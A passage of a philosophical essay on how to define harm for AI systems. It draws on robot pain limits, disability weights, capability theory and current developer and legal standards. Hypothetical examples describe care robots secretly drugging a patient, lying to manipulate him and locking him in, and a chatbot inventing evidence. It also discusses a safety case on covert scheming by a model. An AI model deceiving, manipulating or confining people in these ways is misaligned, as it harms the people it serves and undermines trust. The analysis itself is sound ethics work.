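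The limit could have been set elsewhere. Earlier recommendations from German accident insurers allowed any strain on the skin and the tissue beneath it that caused no bleeding wounds, fractures or other lasting damage to the skeleton. The first edition of ISO/TS 15066 listed limits that mark the onset of pain, according to Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute that worked on refining them. The institute had also been testing robot collisions on volunteers to find better limits. Demaitre (2016), in *Fraunhofer IFF Robots Punch People for Research*, explains that the onset of pain seemed an unsuitable threshold because it would restrict the force and pressure of collisions so much. A robot that must never hurt anyone it bumps into has to move slowly or stay away from people. How much pain to accept for the sake of production depends on what people value, so measuring when pain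 begins can't settle it.

The committee that writes the standard also had to decide whose pain to base the limits on. Men and metalworkers could generally take more pressure than the other volunteers, so limits based on metalworkers alone would let robots press harder. Muttray and colleagues suspect that very anxious people stayed away from the experiment, but they don't think this matters, because people who work with robots are probably less anxious too. That may be true in a car factory, but it would be a poor assumption in a nursing home.

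Muttray and colleagues warn that their results don't carry over to people who are ill. Someone with nerve damage from diabetes, for example, might feel nothing until the skin broke. The man with the mending hip is older than anyone they tested. ISO (2025), the body that publishes the standard, also says the standard doesn't cover access by the public or by non-working adults. So the designers of his care robot would need new measurements.

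Setting a pain limit also requires deciding how many people to protect. A limit of 15 newtons on the chewing muscle would still allow contacts that hurt about half of the volunteers, and a limit of 9 newtons would allow contacts that hurt about a tenth. Protecting everybody may be impractical. In *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*, the pressure at which people began to feel pain at a single point on the body ranged from about 6 to 127 newtons per square centimetre. A limit that spared the most sensitive person would be about a twentieth of what the least sensitive could take without pain.

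### Who is healthier?

A care robot can also affect its patient's sleep, mood and hearing, which can't be compared in newtons. The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the health lost to hundreds of diseases and injuries worldwide, uses disability weights to compare such different effects. The weights range from 0, for full health, to 1, for a loss of health equivalent to death.

*Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* reports that a panel of ten health experts rated 483 conditions for the first large set of weights, published in 1996. Critics objected to relying on so few people, all of them professionals. For the 2010 edition, Salomon, Vos and colleagues instead surveyed members of the public, 13,902 in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States and 16,328 online (*Common values in assessing health outcomes from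 disease and injury*, 2012). Respondents read short, non-technical descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and chose the one they regarded as healthier. In the household surveys, each respondent compared 15 pairs.

The method gets its numbers from disagreement. If respondents split evenly over two conditions, the conditions are probably about equally bad, while near-unanimity suggests that one is much worse. In symbols,

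$$P(i \text{ judged healthier than } j) = \Phi(h_i - h_j)$$

where $h_i$ is the position of condition $i$ on a scale of health and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 50 per cent of people choose the first condition, the two are level. If 84 per cent do, they are one unit apart, and if 98 per cent do, about two.

This puts the conditions in order and spaces them out, but it doesn't show how any of them compares with death. For that, some of the online respondents compared programmes that save lives with programmes that prevent illness. If you think that preventing 5,000 cases of a lifelong condition does as much for a population's health as preventing 1,000 deaths, you are in effect giving the condition a weight of 1,000/5,000 = 0.2. Salomon and colleagues collected such answers for 30 conditions and used them to convert the whole scale:

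$$\ln\frac{w_i}{1-w_i} \approx a - b\,h_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the disability weight, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to those answers.

For the 2013 edition, Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, added 30,660 respondents from Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Some of the 235 weights are:

| Condition | 2010 edition | 2013 edition |
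|---|---|---|
| Infertility, no previous child | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Blindness | 0.195 | 0.187 |
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Broken hip, short term | 0.308 | 0.258 |
| Spinal cord injury below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 |
| Depression, moderate episode | 0.406 | 0.396 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease, severe | 0.383 | 0.408 |
| Schizophrenia, acute | 0.756 | 0.778 |

A designer could subtract a weight from 1 and use the result in a formal definition of harm, either as a person's actual level or as the default utility. If the woman with lung disease has the severe form listed in the table, her level would be about 0.59, which happens to be close to the invented figure.

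### A year of deafness in a city

To find the years lived with disability in a given year, epidemiologists multiply the number of people who have a condition by its weight. If 10,000 people in a city are completely deaf all year, the result is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.215 = 2{,}150 \text{ years}$$

The total burden, measured in disability-adjusted life years, also includes the years of life that people lose by dying early. On this scale, a year of deafness for these 10,000 people equals the loss from 43 deaths that each come 50 years early. With the 2010 weight of 0.033, the loss would be 330 years, or fewer than seven such deaths.

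The GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, still calculate the burden in this way, with a correction for people who have several conditions. If the man with the broken hip were also completely deaf, adding his two weights would give 0.47. The usual correction multiplies the health he has left:

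$$1 - (1-0.258)(1-0.215) \approx 0.42$$

The weight for deafness rose more than sixfold because Salomon and colleagues added difficulties in communicating and relating to other people to its description. The weight for a treated spinal injury rose about as much when they added incontinence. They had good reason to fill these gaps, but they had to decide which consequences of deafness to include in a few dozen words. The new description also fits some deaf people badly, including the Deaf teacher, who has no trouble relating to the people around her.

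### Why the researchers stopped asking about welfare

Early versions of the study didn't clearly separate health from well-being. In their 2012 paper, Salomon and colleagues explicitly chose to measure only health. Well-being depends on more than health, so the same illness may reduce a person's well-being more in a country without health insurance. They expected people from different cultures to agree more about health than about well-being, and pointed out that health already has a special status in law and public policy.

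People largely agreed. Each survey's results correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or more, except in Bangladesh, where the figure was 0.75. But people can still disagree about how large a loss is when the correlation is high. *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* surveyed 37,318 people and also found a high correlation with the 2013 weights, but 55 of 226 weights differed by more than a factor of two.

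Less is known about whether people agree about death, because the 2010 household surveys didn't include the questions about life-saving programmes. The conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 therefore relies on volunteers who found the survey online, and 93 per cent of the online sample had higher education. The Europeans' answers to these questions seemed invalid, so the researchers reused the 2010 answers. No one knows whether villagers in Bangladesh would trade deafness against death at the same rate as the online volunteers.

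Asking only about health also makes the weights less useful for measuring harm. Under the 2013 weights, a childless woman loses 0.008 of a healthy year, or about three days, for each year of infertility. A designer using this weight would record almost no harm to the woman whose robot secretly fed her contraceptives. Infertility may be a small loss of *health*, but she would be furious for other reasons.

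### Do values still get in?

Some health economists argue that health and well-being can't be separated. I think the paired question gives them a good argument. Suppose you have to say who is healthier, a blind man or a man whose back always hurts. You can rank two hips by how well they work, as Hausman does, but eyes and backs do different jobs. You have to decide how much seeing matters compared with being free of pain, which is hard to do without thinking about what people want to do with their lives.

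Sight and freedom from pain have no common unit until somebody supplies one. This is a problem for a defender who replies that respondents are estimating a fact, the person's overall level of functioning. Thorell's unit, life expectancy, is factual, but it would put the loss from blindness or back pain close to zero, which is clearly not what the respondents had in mind.

In one case, drug dependence, Salomon and colleagues themselves suspect that moral disapproval affected the answers. Its descriptions mentioned drugs, although most other descriptions left out the cause of the problem. The researchers think this may have raised the weights, partly because respondents disapproved and partly because they imagined other illnesses that addicts often have. In the 2010 edition, dependence on heroin or other opioids got a weight of 0.641, slightly above the 0.625 for the lasting effects of a severe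 brain injury.

The choice of respondents matters too. Gabbe, Lyons and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort*, used reports from 29,770 injured people instead of a panel's opinions. Patients know their own condition best, but Salomon and colleagues worry that people who have adapted to a condition will understate the loss. The same dispute arises over how disabled people rate their quality of life. The usual reason for asking the public is that its views should guide policy in a democracy. That reason is sensible for dividing up a government health budget, but weak for a robot that has to judge what it has done to a particular patient.

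### Describing function without adding it up

The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (2001) records functioning differently. It covers the body, what a person can do, how they take part in life, and the features of their surroundings that help or hinder them. It distinguishes capacity (what someone can do in a standard environment) from performance (what they do in their actual one). It would record the Deaf teacher as having a complete loss of hearing for most sounds, no difficulty holding a conversation at her school, and serious difficulty doing so at a hospital without an interpreter.

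Disability weights usually omit this information. *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, for instance, applies the same weights in every country, however much support autistic people get there. One exception is a missing leg, which the 2013 edition of the weights puts at 0.039 with treatment and 0.173 without.

The classification doesn't combine its entries into one score, so its users don't have to decide how much hearing is worth compared with walking. But if a robot can protect only one of the two, the classification won't help it choose.

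### Where the judgement enters

The limits on robots show that a narrow physical standard can work. Once the committee has set a limit, a technician can check a robot against it with a force gauge, and two technicians with different values should get the same reading. The committee makes its value judgements after the thresholds have been measured, when it chooses pain or injury as the limit, whose thresholds to use and how many people to protect. Someone who disagrees with those choices can use the same Mainz data to set a different limit.

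With disability weights, the judgement enters much earlier. The researchers decide what to mention in each description, and the respondents' judgements of how much each loss matters are the data. A designer who thinks the respondents undervalue fertility has to ask different people, ask a different question, or substitute her own number, because measuring ovarian function more carefully wouldn't change their judgements.

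The robot standard avoids much of this difficulty because it never has to compare a sore finger with a sore jaw. Each has its own limit, and a robot can usually respect both. But if a care robot's patient stumbles, the robot may have to either grip his arm hard enough to bruise it or let him fall on his mending hip. A strict contact limit would forbid the grip, though almost anybody would want the robot to exceed the limit. That choice is easy because the fall would injure him so much more than the grip. If the robot had to choose between protecting the patient's hearing and protecting his sleep, its designer would need something like a disability weight, and people could reasonably disagree about what that weight should be.

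## Can a baseline that is not value-neutral still guide an AI system?

A designer who has to weigh a patient's hearing against his sleep needs a rule before everyone agrees how much each matters, so the rule will rest on somebody's values. It can still be useful, just as the limits on how much pain factory robots may cause are useful even though they rest on a value judgement too.

If a baseline depends on values, it matters whether people who disagree about other things can accept it, whether it stays the same while an AI system acts on it, and whether people who are treated badly because of it can get it changed. The classification of homosexuality as a mental disorder had wide support among psychiatrists in 1965, but gay people had to protest for years to get it corrected.

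### A political reason to protect normal functioning

The philosopher Norman Daniels, in *Just Health Care* (1985), and later work, defends normal functioning on openly political grounds. He accepts a biological norm close to Boorse's, but he doesn't expect biology to show why anyone should care about it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Disease and injury reduce normal functioning.
2. Reduced functioning narrows the range of life plans that a person can reasonably pursue.
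3. A just society protects each person's fair share of that range.
4. So a just society protects normal functioning, through medicine and public health among other things.

The third step extends John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, which Rawls applied mainly to jobs and public offices. The range consists of the plans that reasonable people in a particular society are likely to form, so it depends on the society's wealth and technology. Dyslexia narrows it greatly where most jobs involve reading, but hardly at all where nobody reads. A person's fair share also depends on their talents. Daniels adjusts the range for age, so the man with the mending hip has a claim to the plans open to people at his stage of life, which include walking to the shops but probably not playing professional football.

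Daniels's view gives a designer a reason to rank some losses above others. Survey respondents gave infertility a weight of only 0.008, but on this view it is a serious loss because having children is part of many life plans.

The ranking is still too coarse to guide a robot. Suppose two women are equally gifted violinists, but one has given up music for accountancy. If a robot leaves each of them with a stiff finger, they lose the same share of the range, but only the working violinist loses her livelihood. Daniels ignores people's actual plans because a public health system shouldn't owe more to people with more demanding ambitions. That is sensible for dividing a budget, but a robot working near the violinist's hands isn't dividing one, so it ought to take her profession into account.

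Medical ethicists also discuss two boys who will grow to about 160 centimetres. One lacks growth hormone because of a brain tumour, and the other has short parents. Only the first has a dysfunction, but being short will limit their lives equally. Daniels admits that the line between them looks arbitrary, but he defends it as one that people with different views of the good life can apply in public.

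Daniels gives a good reason to protect normal functioning, but no reason to limit a theory of harm to it. If functioning matters because it protects opportunity, then money matters for the same reason. A thief who empties a pensioner's savings account may close off as many plans as a broken hip would.

The range of opportunities can also shrink. If AI systems did nearly all of a society's reading, a person who lost the ability to read would lose little opportunity, and the standard would stop protecting that ability. Citizens could at least argue about whether they wanted such a society, but they would have no occasion to argue if a statistical baseline drifted.

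### What people are able to do and be

The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, judges how people are faring by what they are able to do and be. Its followers use "functioning" in a different sense from Boorse. For them, visiting a friend is a functioning, and so is being well fed. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn the approach into a mathematical model of how AI can assist people:

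$$b_i = f(x_i;\, s_i, c_i)$$

Here $x_i$ lists the resources available to person $i$, $c_i$ her own characteristics and $s_i$ the relevant conditions of her society. The function $f$ is the way she chooses to use her resources, and $b_i$ lists the functionings that result. Her freedom $Q_i$ is the set of all the lists she could have reached by choosing differently:

$$Q_i = \{\, f(x;\, s_i, c_i) : x \in \mathcal{X}_i,\ f \in \mathcal{F} \,\}$$

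where $\mathcal{X}_i$ contains the resources she could get and $\mathcal{F}$ the ways she could use them. A two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs, and as her legs weaken it becomes dangerous. A stairlift would help, and so might physiotherapy or a city that offers old people ground-floor flats. The model has a place for all three, whereas a model of a normal body has a place only for the legs.

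London and Heidari are modelling assistance, but their notation also suggests a test for loss. An event clearly narrows someone's freedom if everything she can do afterwards was open to her before, and something that was open to her no longer is:

$$Q_i^{\text{after}} \subsetneq Q_i^{\text{before}}$$

This handles several cases that a standard of dysfunction could not. The pensioner whose savings disappear has lost options, and so has a man whose robot locks him in his flat. A woman whose robot hides a contraceptive pill in her food has lost the option of having children, while a woman who chooses to take the pill keeps that option because she can stop. The robot's lie about the crying grandson is a harder case, because the man ends up able to do more. But London and Heidari count information as a resource, so a designer could say that the lie deprived him of one.

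Most changes give people some options and take away others. If the man moves into a care home, he gains nurses and loses his garden, so neither set contains the other and someone has to compare them. Engineers would usually give each outcome a single score. London and Heidari object that this assumes everything in a life can go on one scale. They hold that people have a right to a basic minimum in each of several separate areas. Suppose a robot can choose between two plans for its patient, with invented scores from 0 to 1:

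| Plan | Mobility | Company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long exercise sessions, few visitors | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Short exercise sessions, more visitors | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

A robot that maximised the total would choose the first plan. If each area must score at least 0.4, the robot has to choose the second, because no amount of mobility makes up for leaving the man without company.

A minimum of this kind doesn't have to fall when the average does. If most old people became lonely, 0.3 would still be too little company. But someone has to choose the areas and set the minimums. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, while Sen prefers to leave the list to public debate. The model also includes only functionings that matter to some plausible life plan, and the devout father and his daughter may disagree about which plans are plausible.

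London and Heidari offer the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They don't intend anyone to turn it into software that checks compliance, and they expect ethical and technical obstacles to doing so. They also warn that a system can remedy a person's deficit without helping them if the remedy does nothing for the projects they care about. An assistant that pressed the Deaf teacher to get a cochlear implant could easily make that mistake.

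### Health as a target

In *How to Be a Naturalist and a Social Constructivist about Diseases*, Conley and Glackin (2021) argue that values belong in the definition of health and that a definition can include them and still be scientific. They start from the idea that any norm of health is a reference point, like the origin of a coordinate system. Someone plotting where guests are standing in a room could measure from the door, the buffet or the fire exit. The guests' positions are real whichever she picks, but some choices suit her purpose better.

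Evolutionary biologists want to explain and predict. They can reasonably measure from whatever natural selection favoured, because organisms tend to cluster around it. But medicine mainly tries to change people's condition. Conley and Glackin compare it to engineering, where the useful reference point is the design the engineers are trying to realise. A norm of health should therefore be a target, and they think social values are the best source of one.

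An AI system that has to avoid harming people also acts on them, so the argument seems to apply to it. A norm that counts stiff, painful knees as fine because most eighty-year-olds have them is of little use in a care robot. But an engineer gets her target from a client, and it is less clear who should set the target for a patient's body.

Conley and Glackin's answer is social judgement. On their definition, to call a biological or behavioural state a disease is to regard it as:

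- intolerable;
- not a moral failing of the person who has it;
- not worth reorganising society to neutralise fully;
- worth spending resources to correct or relieve.

Adult illiteracy meets all four of these criteria, and Conley and Glackin are willing to call it a disease, reasoning that something has disrupted the development appropriate to a modern society. The biological accounts differed on illiteracy when the example was a child who couldn't learn to read.

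Deafness shows how the last two criteria work. A society could remove nearly all the disadvantage of being deaf by banning speech. Hardly anyone thinks that would be worth it, but most people would pay for some help. Many Deaf people deny that deafness meets the first criterion, since they don't regard being deaf as intolerable. Conley and Glackin leave open whose judgement decides. They say that a democracy should ask whose attitudes count in which cases and for what purposes, and that democracies are better at defusing such conflicts than at finding the true answer.

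A chatbot can't get a public decision during a conversation, but it can recognize that the choice of baseline depends on what the baseline is for. The teacher's attitude should settle whether she has surgery, while a public decision can settle how much to spend on interpreters.

Another part of the theory is useful for finding prejudice. A racist might think sickle-cell disease isn't worth treating because it mostly affects people of African descent. Conley and Glackin block this judgment by applying their criteria to the type of condition, regardless of who has it. A developer could do something similar by changing a patient's race in a test case and checking whether the model's answer changes. But the same rule hides the difference between the teacher and the man who lost his hearing to meningitis, so it is a poor measure of how much a loss harms someone.

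A machine that followed prevailing attitudes in 1965 would have classified homosexuality as a disease on these criteria too. Conley and Glackin can reply that a disease judgement is mistaken if the values behind it are mistaken. The machine would still have made the mistake, but people trying to correct it could have argued directly about whether homosexuality was intolerable, without first having to show that the psychiatrists' classification depended on values.

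Thorell keeps values out of the definition and lets them into the reasons for choosing it. The body mass index is a good comparison. A man who weighs 80 kilograms and is 1.78 metres tall has an index of

$$\frac{80}{1.78^2} \approx 25.2$$

whatever anyone thinks about weight. Doctors calculate this number because it helps them predict conditions such as diabetes. They could also divide his IQ by the length of his nose, and the answer would be just as factual, but it would predict nothing. Health facts are similar, in Thorell's view. The relation between a man's kidneys and those of other men his age exists independently of our interests, and our interests explain why we look at that relation and not at one of the countless others.

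Thorell requires this choice to meet scientific norms, such as being useful for explanation and prediction across many cases, so a culture can't turn whatever it dislikes into a disease. But if scientists have a legitimate interest in reproduction, a definition that serves that interest may still count homosexuality as a disease. Like Boorse, Thorell denies that this would make homosexuality bad, but suggests that scientists might do better to use a word other than "disease".

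Engineers could follow the same advice. In the kidney example, a robot might record that its patient's kidneys filter more slowly than those of about nine in ten men his age. His doctor can check that and decide what to do. If the robot just records "diseased" or "harmed", the doctor can't see which comparison it made.

Even if a definition forecasts kidney failure very well, the robot can't use it alone to decide how much kidney function the man should risk for a week with less pain. For that, the robot needs something like Conley and Glackin's target, and it should give a lot of weight to the man's own view of the trade-off.

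### Learning from the word "crush"

Jebari and Greenberg study harm verbs that express what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at the same time. Someone who says that a cook poisoned his guests, for example, is reporting what went into their bodies and also condemning the act. Jebari and Greenberg analyse these verbs to find the objects, properties, mechanisms and conditions that a machine would have to track. The results can then go into a harm ontology like the one Hutler and colleagues described.

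For "crush", the analysis might look like this. The case is a robot arm that crushes a patient's fingers against a bed rail.

| Feature | What the verb implies | What the robot has to track |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Something is caught between two harder things | Hands near the arm and the rail |
| Properties | It can't bear the load | Force, contact area and the limits for fingers |
| Mechanism | Squeezing, as opposed to cutting or burning | The closing gap and the rising pressure |
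| Conditions | It can't get out of the way | Whether the patient is awake, has noticed the arm and can pull free |

The designer would need measurements like those from Mainz, taken from people like her patient, to put a number on the force, because the verb doesn't specify one.

The evaluation also depends on what is being crushed between the two surfaces. Crushing garlic harms nobody. Crushing a tablet helps a patient who can't swallow it whole, but if the tablet is slow-release, the patient may absorb a day's dose at once. People know hundreds of such exceptions and seldom write them down. A language model is presumably most useful here because it can suggest exceptions that an analyst would forget. Jebari and Greenberg use language models to assist human analysts, who remain in charge of the specification.

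One advantage of the method is that people with very different ideas of a good life mostly agree that poisoning and crushing are harmful. It is also easy to correct, because an engineer can read the list and add what is missing. It works less well for slow harms, because English has no simple verb for some of them, such as when a man gradually stops seeing his friends because he would rather talk to a chatbot.

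Ordinary verbs also reflect common prejudices. For example, "cripple" is a thick harm verb, and a designer who analysed it as she analysed "crush" would build in the view of disability that Barnes disputes. She could not detect this problem using the method alone.

### What developers and lawmakers do now

AI companies mostly name some kinds of harm and explain how to weigh them, without defining harm. The fullest example is *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. It lists physical, psychological, financial and societal harms, and includes non-human beings among the potential victims. It deliberately leaves ethical terms undefined, so that each means whatever it normally means in context and the model doesn't put off decisions until philosophers have settled the matter.

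Instead they list considerations that affect how much a possible harm should count, including its probability, severity and reversibility, how many people it affects, whether they consented and how vulnerable they are. None of these refers to normal functioning, and some make distinctions that a standard of functioning can't. Consent separates the woman who chooses a contraceptive from the one whose robot hides it in her food. Considering vulnerability would protect the user with photosensitive epilepsy, whom tests on typical users would miss.

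Askell and Carlsmith also see a warning sign of manipulation when the person would be upset to learn how the model had influenced them. The man with the mending hip would surely be upset to learn that his grandson had never cried, so the lie is suspect by this test even though it got him walking a month sooner.

The drawback is that two people could apply the same list and reach different conclusions. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that relying on judgement makes a model's behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. They keep absolute rules against a few extreme actions, such as helping someone build a biological weapon.

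In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's goals included preventing "serious harm to users or others" and protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, announced a version organised around five values, including harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This guidance covers how to treat harm and assumes that the model can already recognise it.

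A standard that leaves harm undefined has to rely on examples, so the choice of examples matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in philosophy to the old one and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't help with difficult cases. A model could learn from such examples that a nicked artery is worse than a bumped toe without learning how to respond to the Deaf teacher.

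OpenAI comes closest to using a standard of normal functioning in its mental health work, where it looks for clinical signs. But it started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and the clinicians it consulted agreed with that focus. The urgency of these conditions is a reason to act that doesn't depend on any theory of mental function.

Google DeepMind researchers published an argument that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. They didn't define "severe harm" there, and wrote elsewhere that whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" and that society should decide. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that society has reached no consensus, and that outsiders can't check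 a safety claim if its central term is undefined. The reviewers therefore set their own threshold for a single incident: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

DeepMind's modesty is reasonable in principle, since a company shouldn't decide alone how much harm the public must put up with, but in practice it left the decision to the reviewers. Their $1 billion threshold is open to criticism too, because it excludes one of their two examples of severe harm from a single faulty software update. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone, but the trading firm Knight Capital lost just over $460 million in 2012. Readers can spot this inconsistency because the reviewers gave a specific number.

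Lawmakers have also left room for judgement. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act banned manipulative AI only where it caused or was likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". The Act as adopted in 2024 refers to "significant harm", and its preamble mentions financial interests as well as physical and psychological health. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that cause such harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, regulators should consider, among other things, how severe the harm is, how long it lasts and whether it is reversible.

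The Act protects people whose minds are working normally, even though the word "impair" may suggest dysfunction. For example, a woman who leaves her husband because a chatbot invented evidence of an affair could not make an informed decision, since the information was false.

European consumer law uses a kind of norm. Under a 2005 directive, courts ask how a commercial practice would affect the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. According to the directive's preamble, this is "not a statistical test", and courts must use their own judgement. If a trader could foresee that a practice would mainly affect a vulnerable group, courts consider the average member of that group instead. So judges have worked for two decades with a reference class that changes for moral reasons. They sometimes disagree, but they have to publish their reasons, and a higher court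 can overrule them.

An AI system makes far more decisions than a court and usually gives nobody a way to appeal. To rely on this precedent, its developers would have to provide one. They would also have to keep revising their lists of harms. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) points out that the harms of technologies such as generative AI will change as people find new uses and misuses for them, and as social attitudes change. A list that was right when a model was trained may be out of date while people are still using the model.

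### Is avoiding harm too thin an aim?

Some researchers think that even a perfect list of harms would leave out most of what matters. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, call the usual approach to AI safety "negative alignment", because it consists of preventing bad outcomes. The group includes people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They sort the harms that companies and regulators try to prevent into eleven categories, from weapons and violence to privacy and manipulation. (One category is jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. That is a way of causing harm, not a kind of harm.)

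Laukkonen and colleagues compare AI safety to twentieth-century psychology, which concentrated on diagnosing and treating dysfunction. Psychologists became good at detecting depression, but a test for depression doesn't show what makes a life go well. An AI system can likewise avoid everything prohibited and still behave in any of the many ways that are merely "not-unsafe". Laukkonen and colleagues want developers to also have systems aim for human flourishing. They suspect that this would prevent some harms, such as flattery, that developers now tackle one at a time and sometimes only after the damage. Their evidence is that positive psychology can reduce psychiatric symptoms in people, which is only a weak reason to expect a similar effect in language models.

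The criticism applies especially to a baseline of normal functioning. By that standard, an AI tutor that bored a gifted girl for six years but left her memory and reasoning intact would never have harmed her.

Laukkonen and colleagues concede that preventing harm is "more tractable, more measurable, and more defensible across variable value systems". They cite a rise in models' refusal rate for dangerous requests from near zero to over 97 per cent, and it is hard to imagine a comparable figure for wisdom. Preventing harm also has political appeal. A Catholic nun and an atheist can agree that a robot shouldn't injure them, but a robot that tried to make them flourish would have to know what flourishing is for each of them.

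A system that promotes flourishing can therefore become paternalistic, as Laukkonen and colleagues recognise. Their remedy is to let users choose what the system should help them become. If the man with the mending hip asks his robot to nag him about his exercises, the nagging helps him do what he has decided to do. This is a good answer when the choice is the person's own, but a weaker one when the system has helped shape it, as when a lonely user asks her companion app to take up more of her evenings. A user's consent also can't excuse harm to others. Laukkonen and colleagues accept this, since they want positive alignment to add to safety, not replace it.

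A thin standard is also less intrusive as a limit on what a system does than as a goal. Askell and Carlsmith treat their absolute rules as limits. The model must never help with an attack using biological weapons, but the rule doesn't require it to prevent such attacks by any means available. If normal functioning were a goal, an assistant would always have a reason to push the Deaf teacher towards surgery. As a limit, it would only stop the assistant from making anyone's hearing worse.

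A chatbot can always respect such limits by refusing to act. Refusal is less safe for a care robot. If its patient slips in the bath and the robot stands still, it has not damaged his lungs, but he may drown. The robot's designers therefore also have to give it some duties to prevent harm, and for each duty they must decide how far the robot may override the patient's wishes to protect his body.
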